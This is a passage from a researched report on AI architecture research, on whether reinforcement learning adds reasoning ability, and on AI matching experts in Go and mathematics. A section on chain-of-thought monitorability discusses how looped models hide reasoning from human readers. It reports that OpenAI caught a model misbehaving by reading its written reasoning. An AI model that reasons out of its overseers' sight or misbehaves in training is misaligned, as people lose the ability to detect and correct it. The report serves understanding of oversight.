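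Two projects from 2025 tried this at a serious scale. Geiping and colleagues' Huginn and a family of looped language models called Ouro reached about three billion parameters and often matched much larger ordinary models. But running a layer four times costs as much as running four different layers, so a fair comparison has to hold the computation constant. Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, did that with 116 training runs. Every network performed 20 layers of processing per token. An ordinary one had 20 distinct layers, while one that looped four times had only eight: two at the start, four in the loop and two at the end. They fitted the prediction error L with

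L = E + A(N₁ + r^φ N₂)^(−α) + B·D^(−β).

N₁ is the number of parameters that the model uses once, N₂ is the number in the loop, r is the number of passes, and D is the amount of training text. E is the error that no amount of training removes, and A, B, α and β are fitted constants. φ measures how much each extra pass helps, with 0 meaning not at all and 1 meaning as much as a fresh set of layers.

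The fit gave φ = 0.46. With four passes, each looped layer counts as 4^0.46 = 1.89 layers, so the eight distinct layers perform like about 4 + 1.89 × 4 = 11.6 layers but use as much computation as 20. A looped model with 410 million parameters performs like an ordinary one with 580 million, but takes as much computation to train as one with a billion. The looped model was still behind by a similar margin in a run that used about twenty times the computation of the largest run in the main experiment.

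At equal compute, looped models therefore predict text less well than ordinary models. Schwethelm and colleagues cite earlier equal-compute tests in which looped models were also worse at recalling facts but matched or beat ordinary models on reasoning. That makes sense, because facts take up room in the weights and reasoning needs depth. Better designs may also help, since adding parallel connections between the passes raised φ to 0.65.

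Most of the successors from 2026 loop very little. The best small network in *SMELT* (2026), a study of mixture-of-experts models, loops its 12 layers to reach an effective depth of 18. *Scaling Laws for Looped Mixture of Experts* (2026) models the benefit of further loops as having an upper limit. In *LoopCoder-v2* (2026), a coding model did best with a single extra pass. Looping alone brought it only single-digit gains, but combining looping with written reasoning brought more than the sum of their separate gains. Looping seems to improve the individual steps into which the written reasoning divides the problem.

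Clean comparisons between loops and written reasoning are harder to find. *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026) points out that latent reasoning methods usually change both how much the model computes and where it does so, and either change could explain a higher score.

### Astra, and who can read the steps

In September 2026 an anonymous source told The Information that OpenAI had used recurrent depth in GPT-6 Astra. Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, notes that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, did not deny it. He said that the depth of Astra's computation was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". If so, recurrent depth adds little compared with a written chain of thought, which often uses the whole stack thousands of times, and Astra evidently still needs written reasoning.

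One reason developers don't simply loop until the problem is solved is that nobody knows how to train a model to do it. Astral Codex Ten observes that pretraining data has many examples of people thinking in writing for a model to imitate, but none of thinking in lists of numbers. Coconut failed without written solutions, which supports this.

The other reason is safety. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) explains that in an ordinary transformer any long series of dependent steps has to pass through the written text, where people can read it. The text is not a full record of what the network computes, but Hashim reports that OpenAI caught a model misbehaving during training by reading its text. People can't read the internal numbers of a looped model in the same way. LOTUS is a partial exception, because its final numbers translate back into recognisable solution steps. However, training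 on worked solutions made those numbers readable, and the answer comes from the numbers themselves, which may carry more information than the translation shows.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that better base models and some architectural changes improve reasoning without written steps, and concluded that more capable models will be harder to monitor. So written reasoning could become less common even if it remains the more accurate method, or developers could keep using it after a better method exists because they want to read it.

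### Two very small models on ARC-AGI

The most striking results for looping come from networks with no language ability. In June 2025, the startup Sapient Intelligence published the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), which has 27 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than a leading language model. Sapient tested it on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles in which a few pairs of coloured grids illustrate a rule and the solver has to apply it to a new grid. HRM scored 40.3% on the public evaluation puzzles, while OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini had scored 34.5% on ARC-AGI-1. On the harder ARC-AGI-2, HRM scored 5%.

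Sapient credited its model's results to a structure inspired by the brain. One module updates slowly and is supposed to plan, while another updates several times for each step of the first and works out the details. An outer loop runs the whole process again on the result, up to 16 times, so a grid can pass through the equivalent of 384 layers.

HRM scored 32% on ARC-AGI-1 and 2% on ARC-AGI-2 when ARC Prize tested it on its unpublished, semi-private puzzles. ARC Prize's analysis, *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* (2025), found that the brain-inspired part hardly mattered. When an ordinary transformer of similar size replaced the two modules, without any tuning, it came within about five points of HRM's score. The outer refinement loop had a large effect, with one round adding 13 points over none and eight rounds doubling the one-round score.

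They also found that HRM learned mostly from the examples for the puzzles it was tested on, rather than learning general skills from a large collection of puzzles. It identifies each puzzle by a number and has to train on that puzzle's example pairs before it can attempt an answer. When the analysts trained it only on the examples from the 400 evaluation puzzles, it still scored 31%, compared with 41% for the full training set. Much of the rest came from data that people had designed. Sapient made more examples by rotating, reflecting and recolouring the grids, then took a vote among the answers to the different versions.

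Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, a researcher at Samsung, drew the obvious conclusion and removed the hierarchy. Her Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), from *Less is More* (2025), has seven million parameters in a single network f of two layers. It keeps the puzzle x, a current answer y and some working z. Each cycle updates the working six times and the answer once:

z ← f(x, y, z), y ← f(y, z).

| Model | Parameters | ARC-AGI-1, public | ARC-AGI-1, semi-private | ARC-AGI-2, public | ARC-AGI-2, semi-private |
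|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRM | 27 million | 40.3% | 32% | 5.0% | 2% |
| TRM | 7 million | 44.6% | 40% | 7.8% | 6.2% |

TRM solved 87.4% of hard sudokus and HRM 55%. To save memory, HRM had passed the error back through only the last steps of each cycle. When Jolicoeur-Martineau put that shortcut into TRM, its score fell to 56.5%, so nearly the whole advantage depended on training the recursion end to end. Using four layers instead of two lowered the score to 79.5%, presumably because a larger network overfits when trained on only a thousand sudokus.

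This result favors simple learned mechanisms, since a plain loop, properly trained, beat a network based on an elaborate theory of how the brain plans. But the result is narrow. The version of TRM that did best on sudokus has no attention, and it solved none of the mazes in another test, where the version with attention solved 85.3%. Neither network can take on a new puzzle without further training, whereas a language model can read one in its prompt. By December 2025, GPT-5.2 Pro, a general language model that reasons in writing, had passed 90% on ARC-AGI-1.

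### Bytes instead of tokens

Tokenization is an added technique, though it is so familiar that people rarely list it as one. Before pretraining begins, a separate program finds common strings of characters and gives each a number. The network never adjusts this vocabulary, and because it receives "strawberry" as one or a few numbers, it has to learn the spelling indirectly. The simplest alternative would be to feed the network raw bytes, the units in which computers store text. But an English token averages roughly four or five bytes, so running every layer of the network on each byte would take several times as much computation.

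Meta's Byte Latent Transformer (Pagnoni and colleagues, 2024) gets around this by grouping bytes into patches of varying length. A small network predicts each byte from those before it, and a new patch starts wherever the prediction is very uncertain. The end of a long word is usually easy to predict, so it stays in one patch, while the first letter of the next word often starts a new one. A lightweight network then summarises each patch, the large transformer runs once per patch, and another lightweight network turns the result back into bytes.

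Pagnoni and colleagues trained a byte model with eight billion parameters, using the same amount of computation as for a model with Llama 3's tokeniser. The byte model averaged 61.1% on seven benchmarks, and the token model averaged 60.0%. On a test of spelling and rearranging letters, the byte model scored 54.1% and the token model 27.5%.

The network that chooses the boundaries trains separately, so this isn't end-to-end learning. H-Net (Hwang, Wang and Gu, 2025) learns the boundaries along with everything else. At position t, it compares a summary q of the current byte with a summary k of the one before, and calculates the probability of a boundary as

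p = ½(1 − cos(q, k)).

When neighbouring vectors are similar, their cosine is close to 1 and a boundary between them is unlikely. The network places a boundary wherever its probability, p, is at least one half. People still choose a target for the average segment length, and an extra training term steers the network toward it.

H-Net beat a token-based transformer when both had equal computation and data. Adding a second level, which combines the first level's groups into larger ones, let it match a token-based model twice its size. Its advantage was largest in domains where human ideas about words help least. On DNA, for example, it used data nearly four times as efficiently.

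Of the four proposed replacements, byte models have the clearest wins at equal compute, but as far as is publicly known, every leading language model still uses a fixed tokeniser. Even research on new architectures uses them; Schwethelm and colleagues used Llama 2's. Patches of unpredictable length are hard to process efficiently on chips designed for regular batches, and H-Net took up to twice as long to train as an ordinary model with the same amount of arithmetic. A developer would have to accept slower training and rebuild a lot of software for an average gain of about a point on English benchmarks. The case would be stronger for Chinese, code or DNA, but someone would still have to show that the advantage holds at the size of a frontier model.

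### Learning from the job instead of taking notes

During a long job, current products either summarise old text, which is called compaction, or have the model keep notes. Both methods lose information, and the model has to decide what to keep before it knows what it will need. Patel's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* describes optimists who expect longer contexts to make both methods unnecessary, so that the model's weights never have to change.

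A transformer that keeps everything has to store numbers for every token at every layer. A model with the dimensions of Llama 3 70B needs about a third of a megabyte per token. If an employee read and wrote 100,000 tokens a day, six months of work would be about 12.5 million tokens and take roughly four terabytes to store, and each new token would have to attend to all of it. Newer designs store much less, so this engineering problem may well get solved. Patel's second objection is that people compress what they learn, and that doing so helps them generalise.

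*End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (Tandon, Dalal and colleagues, 2025) has the model compress what it reads into its weights. The network attends only to the last 8,000 tokens. After each 1,000 it takes a training step on the text it has just read:

W ← W − η∇ℓ(W),

where W stands for some of the weights in the top quarter of the layers, ℓ is the error in predicting those tokens, and η sets the size of the step. A context of 128,000 tokens leads to 128 such updates. Ordinary pretraining wouldn't prepare a network for this, so the researchers pretrain it to have low error after the updates, which means that the initial weights learn to be good at learning.

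With three billion parameters and the same training text, this model kept up with full attention in predicting text as contexts grew, while other designs with a fixed-size memory fell behind. At 128,000 tokens it read the context 2.7 times as fast, but training at short context lengths took 3.4 times as long. It was also much worse at retrieving a particular detail from a long text, which compression would be expected to lose. It was not compared with written notes, which keep exact details if the model records them. The changed weights last only for the current text, so the next user gets the original model.

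Continual learning again raises the problem of networks that get worse as they keep training. In a 2024 *Nature* paper, Dohare and colleagues, including Sutton, trained networks on thousands of tasks in succession, each of which was to tell two kinds of photograph apart. With ordinary training, accuracy on a new task could fall from 89% early on to 77% by the two-thousandth, about the accuracy of a linear model. Their remedy was continual backprop, which Sutton and Javed now propose for Oak Lab's agents. At each step, it replaces a tiny fraction of the network's units, choosing those with the smallest outputs and outgoing weights. The new units' outgoing weights start at zero so that adding them doesn't change the network's output, and they can't be replaced until they have had time to become useful. With this method, accuracy held up over the whole series of tasks.

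The photograph experiment shows that a network can keep its ability to learn, which is one requirement of continual learning, though the networks tested were small and none were language models. The experiment doesn't establish Sutton's claim, made to Sequoia Capital, that catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable" with the ideas behind this algorithm. It measured how well a network learned the current task, not whether it remembered earlier ones. A unit that matters only for an old task may look useless during a new one, and replacing it would cause forgetting.

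The leading products still rely on compaction, notes and longer contexts. Users can read and correct notes, and using them keeps one customer's secrets out of a model that serves everybody.

### Predicting summaries instead of tokens

LeCun's proposal would replace the training target itself. V-JEPA 2, which Meta released in June 2025, learns to predict a summary of the hidden parts of a video. Assran and colleagues trained it on over a million hours of video, then used less than 62 hours of robot-arm recordings to train a second network to predict how the summary will change after a given movement. To plan, the robot receives a picture of the goal, tests many movements in the model, and carries out the one whose predicted summary is closest to the goal's summary. According to Transformer, the robot could move unfamiliar objects on command.

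Meta compared V-JEPA 2 with a version of NVIDIA's Cosmos, which generates detailed video of the future. V-JEPA 2 took 16 seconds to plan each movement, while Cosmos took four minutes. V-JEPA 2 picked up a cup and put it in the right place in 80% of attempts, and Cosmos failed every time. This supports LeCun's argument that predicting every detail is wasteful. But there were few attempts, the two systems were not trained equally, and people supplied pictures of the intermediate goals for the longer tasks.

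None of that work tests the method against next-token prediction. VL-JEPA, from December 2025, comes closer. Given an image or video and a question about it, the model predicts a summary of the answer's meaning, and a small decoder turns the summary into words only when they are needed. With the same vision network and data, it did better than a model trained to predict the answer's tokens, using half as many trainable parameters. A correct description can be worded in many ways, so a target that ignores wording should help. VL-JEPA's results provide little evidence about proofs or programs, where the exact symbols matter.

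Some of LeCun's own work combines the two targets. *LLM-JEPA* (2025), which he wrote with Huang and Balestriero, keeps next-token prediction and adds a second task, in which the model predicts the summary of a piece of code from the summary of its description. This improved accuracy but required extra passes through the network during training. LeCun's company, AMI Labs, aims more broadly to build models that predict the effects of actions in many settings, perhaps including office work. According to Transformer, planning with such models is still limited to fairly short, specific tasks. The leading language models still train on tokens.

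## Does reinforcement learning teach new abilities?

No proposed alternative has replaced written reasoning trained by reinforcement learning (RL), so it matters a great deal what that training does to a model. It might teach the model to solve problems it couldn't solve before, or it might only make reliable what the model already did occasionally. In the second case, the base model limits what RL can achieve. Because base models learn mostly from text that people wrote, more RL would then bring a laboratory's models closer to the best of that text but not beyond it.

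### Two problems, sixty-four attempts

Researchers usually test this with pass@k, the expected share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems in 10% of its attempts, and that after RL it solves the first in 90% of attempts and never solves the second. Its pass@1 has risen from 10% to 45%. With 64 attempts per problem, the base model solves each at least once with probability 1 − 0.9⁶⁴, or about 99.9%. The trained model is almost certain to solve the first but can't solve the second, so its pass@64 is only 50%. The base model overtakes it at seven attempts, with a pass@7 of 52%.

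Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real*, found two real problems from the 2024 AIME that behave almost exactly like this. A model with 1.5 billion parameters solved each of them in 14 of 128 attempts. After a long course of RL called ProRL, it solved one in 105 of 128 attempts and the other in none.

The claim that a model can never solve a problem needs care. *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) points out that a language model gives every possible text a probability above zero. With unlimited attempts, even a poor model would eventually write a correct solution to any problem. Researchers can only measure whether a model succeeds within a set number of attempts, and the result can depend on that number.

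### The case that RL only sharpens

The best-known evidence comes from *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which compared base models with RL-trained versions on six sets of mathematics problems. It mostly used Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and a Llama model with 8 billion. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva benchmark, the largest base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version at 128 attempts. The results were similar for programming problems and questions about images.

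Yue and colleagues also followed a 7-billion-parameter model through its training:

| RL steps | pass@1, training problems | pass@256, training problems | pass@1, new problems | pass@256, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

After step 150, the model kept getting better at its training problems but hardly improved on new ones, and it could no longer solve some problems at all.

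Their comparison of six RL algorithms is less one-sided. On MATH500, an easier benchmark, all six trained models had a slightly higher pass@256 than the base model. On the new problems from the harder set, three of the six did. The differences are small in both directions, so I don't treat them as gains, but the results don't fit the claim that base models consistently score higher.

They also argued that the trained model's solutions already exist in the base model, because the base model assigns them a high probability. They measured this by perplexity, which averages over all the tokens in a text, and an average can hide a few decisive steps that the base model is unlikely to take. If the base model gives ten tokens of a 1,000-token solution a probability of 1% instead of 80%, the solution's perplexity rises by less than 5%, but the model becomes about 10¹⁹ times less likely to write that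 exact solution, though it may still find others. They also sampled only two problems for this test.

Distillation trains a small model on solutions written by a stronger one. Unlike the model trained with reinforcement learning, the distilled model scored higher than the base model at every number of attempts, so network size alone doesn't explain the limit.

### Gains and losses, problem by problem

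Wu and colleagues, some of whom had worked on ProRL, counted the questions a model could solve only after reinforcement learning and those it could solve only before. They allowed thousands of attempts on most questions. Out of about 3,400 questions, the second version of ProRL solved 48 that its base model never did and failed on 175 that the base model had solved. Losses outnumbered gains in every model they tested, though both were small in larger models. One with 14 billion parameters gained 8 questions and lost 23.

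The totals hide large differences between tasks. On a hard graph-colouring puzzle, ProRL raised first-attempt success from 12% to 96%, but the base model and the ProRL model both reached 100% with 2,048 attempts. On a puzzle about counting legs, ProRL raised first-attempt success from 4% to 28%, but with 1,024 attempts the base model reached 40% and the ProRL model only 30%. On three other kinds of puzzle, the ProRL model was still ahead at the largest number of attempts tested. Of the 48 newly solved questions, 39 were outside mathematics.

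ProRL also started from a model that DeepSeek had already fine-tuned on solutions written by R1, a far larger model. That fine-tuning taught the smaller model much of what R1 had learned through RL, so further RL had less to add.

Yang checked whether published crossings, where an RL-trained model falls behind its base model as both get more attempts, could be due to chance. Yang retested four RL-trained models from Yue and colleagues' study, and all four fell behind their base models somewhere between 25 and 74 attempts. Only one of the four crossings was statistically significant on a test designed for whole curves, and it was no longer significant after a correction for the number of models tested. The limit on answer length also affects the results, because an unfinished answer counts as wrong. With a limit of 8,000 tokens, one base model ran out of room in 31% of its attempts and its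 RL-trained version in 12%. That pair showed no crossing at 8,000 tokens, an uncertain one at 16,000 and a clear one at 32,000.

On 1,060 competition problems with the longest limit, two models with 1.5 billion parameters clearly fell behind their base model at large budgets, while two with 7 billion did not. ProRL lost 33 problems and gained about 11. On the lost problems, it nearly always finished, so it wasn't running out of space, and more than half the time it gave the same wrong answer. On nine problems of this kind from an earlier run, Yang gave the model the first 128 tokens of a correct solution, and the model failed all 288 attempts. With 4,096 correct tokens, it succeeded 17% of the time.

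Some of these losses must be due to chance, since a model that solves a problem once in 128 attempts on average will fail every attempt in 37% of 128-attempt tests. But when Yang gave the model thousands more attempts at the 22 problems lost in that earlier run, 13 remained unsolved. Among the problems that the base model had solved only once, those that weren't lost were typically solved seven times as often after RL. RL therefore makes most hard problems easier and a few much harder.

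Training on worked solutions seems to avoid this loss. In Wu and colleagues' comparison, it didn't reduce the number of solvable problems on any of six benchmarks, while RL on the same data reduced it on four. Yang trained four small models with GRPO and one on worked solutions, then allowed up to 4,096 attempts at each of 3,000 problems. One of the GRPO models started 23 points ahead of the base model. All four fell behind the base model at around 200 attempts and finished 10 to 17 problems short of it, a margin within the statistical error, while the model trained on solutions finished 24 problems ahead. RL is still better for someone who needs a right answer on the first attempt. But training on worked solutions requires a source for them, so it can't explain how a model would surpass that source.

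### Sharpening without training

If RL only sharpens, choosing more carefully among the base model's answers should give the same result. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) tests this by sampling an answer y with probability proportional to p(y)^α, where p(y) is its probability under the base model. With α = 4, an answer that was twice as probable as another becomes 16 times as probable.

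*Reasoning with Sampling: Cutting at Decision Points* (2026) explains that this differs from turning down the temperature, which sharpens each token separately. Suppose an answer can begin with A, at 40%, or B, at 60%. A leads to one certain continuation, and B to six equally likely ones, so each complete answer beginning with B has a 10% probability. Raising the first token's probabilities to the fourth power makes the model choose B 84% of the time. Doing the same to complete answers makes it choose A 98% of the time. Sharpening complete answers therefore favours openings that lead to one likely answer over openings that lead to many unlikely ones.

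Nobody can add up the probabilities of all possible answers, so Karan and Du have the model repeatedly rewrite part of its answer. A program keeps or rejects each new version, mainly based on how much more probable it is than the old one. They use no verifier or training, and report results about as good as RL's, and sometimes better. *Power-SMC* (2026) describes a version that is 7 to 40 times as fast and did at least as well in 13 of 16 comparisons.

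On harder problems the method has done much worse. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tested it on 120 AIME problems, where RL had raised a 4-billion-parameter model from 10.0% to 19.3%. The method did no better than taking the most probable token each time. On the easier MATH500 it gained about 2 points, compared with 13 for RL. It had particular trouble with long answers, and the share with no final answer rose from 12% to 22%. It might do better with more room to answer or more rewriting, but for now the result is evidence that RL does more than favour what the base model already finds probable.

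In their next experiment, they let the base model write but used the RL model's choice wherever the two models' preferred next tokens differed. This happened at about 4% of positions and recovered 90% of the improvement from RL. Just making the base model begin with "Alright", as the RL model always does, recovered 35%. The base model could evidently carry out most of the reasoning but needed RL for a small number of decisions about what to do next.

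The mixture also kept more variety, solving 67.5% of the problems with 256 attempts, compared with 61.4% for the RL model alone. Running both models takes a lot of compute, but the result suggests that greater accuracy doesn't require losing solvable problems.

### Rewards that carry no information

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao and colleagues, 2025) found that Qwen2.5-Math improved substantially at mathematics even when the rewards were random or favoured wrong answers. It is hard to see how random rewards could teach mathematics, so this looked like strong evidence that RL only brings out abilities a model already has.

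On average, random rewards shouldn't push the model in any direction, because good and bad answers are equally likely to be rewarded. But GRPO clips large updates, which upsets this balance. According to *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025), this kind of training mainly changes the model's entropy, or how widely it spreads its choices. If the approach a model uses most often is usually its best, making it use that approach even more often will raise its score.

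The finding is narrower than it first appeared. Shao and colleagues mostly failed to reproduce it with Llama and OLMo models. Some of the test problems may also have been in Qwen's training data, as *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) argues, and *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) attributes the improvement to shortcuts that retrieve memorised answers. *Exploration vs Exploitation* describes its data as free of overlap, so memorisation may not be the whole explanation. But possible overlap is a concern for other studies of Qwen models too. A base model that has seen the answers will sometimes recall one if given a few hundred attempts, which makes RL appear to add less than it does.

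### The case that RL adds something

ProRL reaches the opposite conclusion to Yue and colleagues. It argues that earlier RL runs were too short and too narrow, and that long training on varied tasks does extend what a model can solve. The puzzles on which the ProRL-trained model keeps its lead support this, but the overall count of gains and losses does not.

Artificial tasks allow a cleaner test, because researchers can make sure that the base model has never seen them. DELTA (2025) is a collection of invented programming problems, some of which the base model fails no matter how many attempts it gets. During RL, the model received almost no reward for a long time, then its accuracy rose abruptly to nearly perfect. This required extra help, such as partial credit for passing some of the tests. *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025) first taught a model simple operations on strings of letters,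 then used RL to train it to combine two of them. The model learned to combine more than two, which it had not practised. Training on written solutions to the same problems didn't have this effect.

When a task has many steps, RL can produce an ability that is new in practice by sharpening skills the base model already has. Suppose a task has ten steps and the base model gets each one right 10% of the time. It will complete the whole task about once in ten billion attempts. If RL raises the success rate on each step to 90%, the model will complete the task about 35% of the time. Most studies that find only sharpening use problems short enough for the base model to solve by chance.

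Wen and colleagues object to counting correct answers without checking the reasoning. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses have a 64% chance of including the right one. When they also required the reasoning to be correct, they found that RL improved it. Yue and colleagues had anticipated the problem and read the solutions to some of the hardest problems themselves. The base model had produced at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 school-level problems and 5 of 6 AIME problems. Guessing therefore can't explain all of the base model's success, but six AIME problems are too few to settle how much it explains.

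Models can also learn from problems they always fail. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) first used 256 attempts per problem to find the edge of a model's ability. They chose 20 problems near that edge, trained the model on a teacher's solutions to them, then continued with RL, and repeated the process three times. Average pass@256 rose by 9.8 points over the base models, whereas ordinary RL lowered it by half a point. The gain is large for so few worked examples, but the model got the new methods from the teacher, and RL then made its use of them reliable.

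### What happens before RL

Many developers now add a stage called mid-training between pretraining and RL, in which the model still learns by predicting tokens, but from selected material that includes a lot of worked reasoning. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, 2025) tested how the stages interact, using artificial problems so that they knew exactly what a model had been trained on. RL extended the model's abilities only if pretraining had left room for improvement and the practice problems were difficult but not out of reach. With the same amount of computation, adding mid-training worked better than RL alone.

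In Patel's *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (2026), John Schulman of Thinking Machines, Beren Millidge of Zyphra and Charlie O'Neill of Baseten discussed why RL has worked so well. According to a Chinese summary by 张, *我们距离RSI还有多远？*, Millidge said that people underrate mid-training, which he estimates takes a model 80% of the way to where it ends up after RL. He also sees an advantage in right-or-wrong rewards. Such a reward provides only one bit of information, but that bit is entirely about success, whereas a model that imitates worked solutions has to match every token, most of which don't matter.

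If Millidge's 80% is roughly right, the "base" model in comparisons that start after mid-training already has a lot of ability that it learned from synthetic reasoning text. Earlier models trained with RL may have written some of that text. The base model's performance then doesn't show what a model can learn from human writing alone.

O'Neill described individual tasks on which a model's success rate rises from 0.5% to 90% during RL. A model with a 0.5% success rate has a 99% chance of solving a problem at least once in 1,024 attempts, so a pass@k study with that budget would find no new ability, though anyone using the model would say it had gained one. O'Neill also said that RL changes the weights very little, which protects what the model already knows but limits how much new knowledge it can take in.

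Schulman was more concerned about the loss of variety. Models trained by RL keep returning to the same themes and character names when they write stories, and many open models have come to sound like Claude because their developers trained them on its output. Variety also narrows in mathematics. In Yang's experiments, the base model gave 18 different answers per problem on average, while the GRPO models gave about 4. Yue and colleagues raised a trained model's temperature, which makes its choice of words more random, until it was as varied as its base model. This didn't bring back the lost approaches, and the trained model still solved fewer problems than the base model when both had many attempts at each one.

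### Which findings conflict

Much of the disagreement is over what to count. Pass@1 can rise while pass@256 falls, as the two-problem example shows. Wen and colleagues count valid reasoning, whereas others count correct answers. DELTA's results are compatible with those of Yue and colleagues because DELTA uses problems designed to be unfamiliar, while Yue and colleagues studied mathematics that the base models had practised heavily.

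Other disagreements are real. Karan and Du match RL by sampling alone, but Zhang, Lu and colleagues fall far short of it on MATH500, which both studies used. The studies used different models, RL runs and length limits, so explaining the difference would require repeating both experiments under the same conditions. The claim that long RL extends a model's overall reach also conflicts with the counts for ProRL, in which losses outnumber gains by more than three to one.

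Results on the artificial tasks contradict the strong version of the sharpening thesis, that RL can never take a model beyond its base. A weaker version fits most of the evidence from mathematics, where the RL runs that outsiders could study mainly made existing abilities reliable. Those runs used small models and little computation by the standards of the leading laboratories, and in nearly all of them the model had to give a single answer to each problem and couldn't act, see what happened and try something else.

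## Have AI systems passed the best humans where answers can be checked?

The best game-playing and mathematical systems work under better conditions than those models did, because they can try something, see whether it works and try again, sometimes for days. Their results are also easier to compare with human ability, because a won game or a checked proof doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the system.

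"Passing humans" can mean at least three things:

- The system is above most experts if it does better than a typical professional at the same task.
- It is above the best expert if nobody can match it under comparable conditions.
- It has produced a new result if it finds something correct that no person had found.

A system can outperform the best experts without discovering anything new, as a pocket calculator does at multiplication. It can also discover something new without outperforming them, since a new theorem may be one that any specialist could easily have proved if they had looked for it. In games, a system can play the best human directly, but in research we can only compare it with people by asking who had tried the problem and for how long.

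### Go, with and without human games

To build AlphaGo, its first Go program to beat professionals, DeepMind trained a network on about 30 million positions from games by strong human players on an internet server. The network learned to predict the next move correctly 57% of the time. It then improved by playing earlier versions of itself, and a second network learned from self-play games to estimate who would win. AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0 in 2015 and Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, 4–1 in 2016.

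AlphaGo Zero (2017) did without the human games. It used one network, which looks at a position and gives a probability P(a) for each move a and an estimate v of the final result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. The program learned like this:

1. Before each move, it searches ahead with 1,600 simulations. Each simulation follows the moves with the highest value of Q(a) + c·P(a)·√N / (1 + n(a)), where Q(a) is the average result found so far after move a, n(a) is how often the search has tried it, N is the total number of tries from that position, and c is a constant.
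2. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the search uses that value to update the averages along the path.
3. The program picks its move with a probability that depends on how often the search tried each one.
4. After the game, training moves v towards the actual result and P towards the proportions in which the search tried the moves.

Suppose c is 1 and the search has made 100 tries. Move A has an average result of 0.10, a probability of 0.5 and 80 tries, so it scores 0.10 + 0.5 × 10/81, or about 0.16. Move B has an average of 0.05 and a probability of 0.2, but with 9 tries it scores 0.05 + 0.2 × 10/10 = 0.25. The search tries B next because B has had far fewer tries.

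Search usually finds better moves than the network would choose alone. The network learns to imitate the search, and the improved network makes the next search better. After three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero beat the version that had played Lee Sedol by 100 games to 0. A larger network trained for 40 days beat the strongest earlier version by 89 games to 11.

Without search during play, its rating fell from 5,185 to 3,055, slightly below the version that had beaten Fan Hui.

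AlphaZero (2018) also applied the same method to chess and shogi. In 1,000 games of chess against Stockfish, then one of the strongest programs, it won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest. These systems clearly play better than the best human experts, and they learned to do so without imitating other players.

People still designed a good deal of these programs. They wrote in the rules, which gave the search a perfect simulator and training a perfect verifier. They also chose the form of the search, its constants, and a network suited to a grid. AlphaGo Zero also used the fact that the rules of Go stay the same when the board is rotated or reflected, which AlphaZero did not use. None of this is advice on how to play well, so AlphaZero remains the best example of Sutton's lesson.

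However, a program that beats the best humans in ordinary games can still play badly in positions that self-play rarely produces. Researchers trained an opponent specifically to beat KataGo, a strong open-source Go program built on similar principles, and the opponent won more than 97% of their games. One of the researchers, Kellin Pelrine, a good amateur player, learned the opponent's strategy and won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based program without a computer's help.

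### From Olympiads to research problems

A proof checker can test whether a mathematical proof is valid, much as the rules of Go determine which moves are legal and who has won. Lean, a programming language for writing proofs, rejects any proof with a step that doesn't follow from earlier ones. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof treats proving as a game in which the position is whatever remains to be proved and each move is a line of Lean.

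Mathematics has no opponent to supply new challenges, so DeepMind had a language model translate about a million problems into some 80 million formal statements. Bad translations did little harm, because AlphaProof could learn from proving or disproving a statement even if it didn't match the original problem. For the hardest problems, AlphaProof also generated many variants, trained on them, and then returned to the original.

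At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, the main contest for school students, AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems. A separate system solved the geometry problem, and together they scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. People had translated the problems into the language Lean, and some solutions took up to three days, while contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours. *Nature* published the AlphaProof paper in November 2025, according to a timeline kept by the Lean FRO, which develops Lean.

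By then general language models had done better. In July 2025 an experimental OpenAI model and Google's Gemini Deep Think each scored 35 points, exactly the threshold for gold. Both wrote their answers in ordinary prose, without Lean, within the contest's time limit. Google had given its model a collection of good solutions and some general tips on Olympiad problems, which Ng would count as the usual piecemeal work. Both models scored higher than most contestants but lower than the best, as five students had perfect scores.

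When Epoch AI launched FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems, in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 problems. Epoch AI had by then fixed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Those errors may account for some of the early failures but can't explain most of the rise. OpenAI paid for the original benchmark and had access to nearly all its questions, which is a reason for some caution about its models' scores.

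Probably no single mathematician could score 97.6%, because the problems come from so many fields. But a specialist wrote each problem and knew the answer, so even a perfect score can't show that a model has produced a new result.

Open problems can test whether AI systems have passed the best humans. Epoch AI found that AI solved only 2 of 68 unsolved problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős within a fixed budget. A larger effort can do more. In May 2026, OpenAI announced that a model had settled Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which had been open for 80 years. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* calls this the first somewhat famous problem solved by a language model.

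### Navier–Stokes

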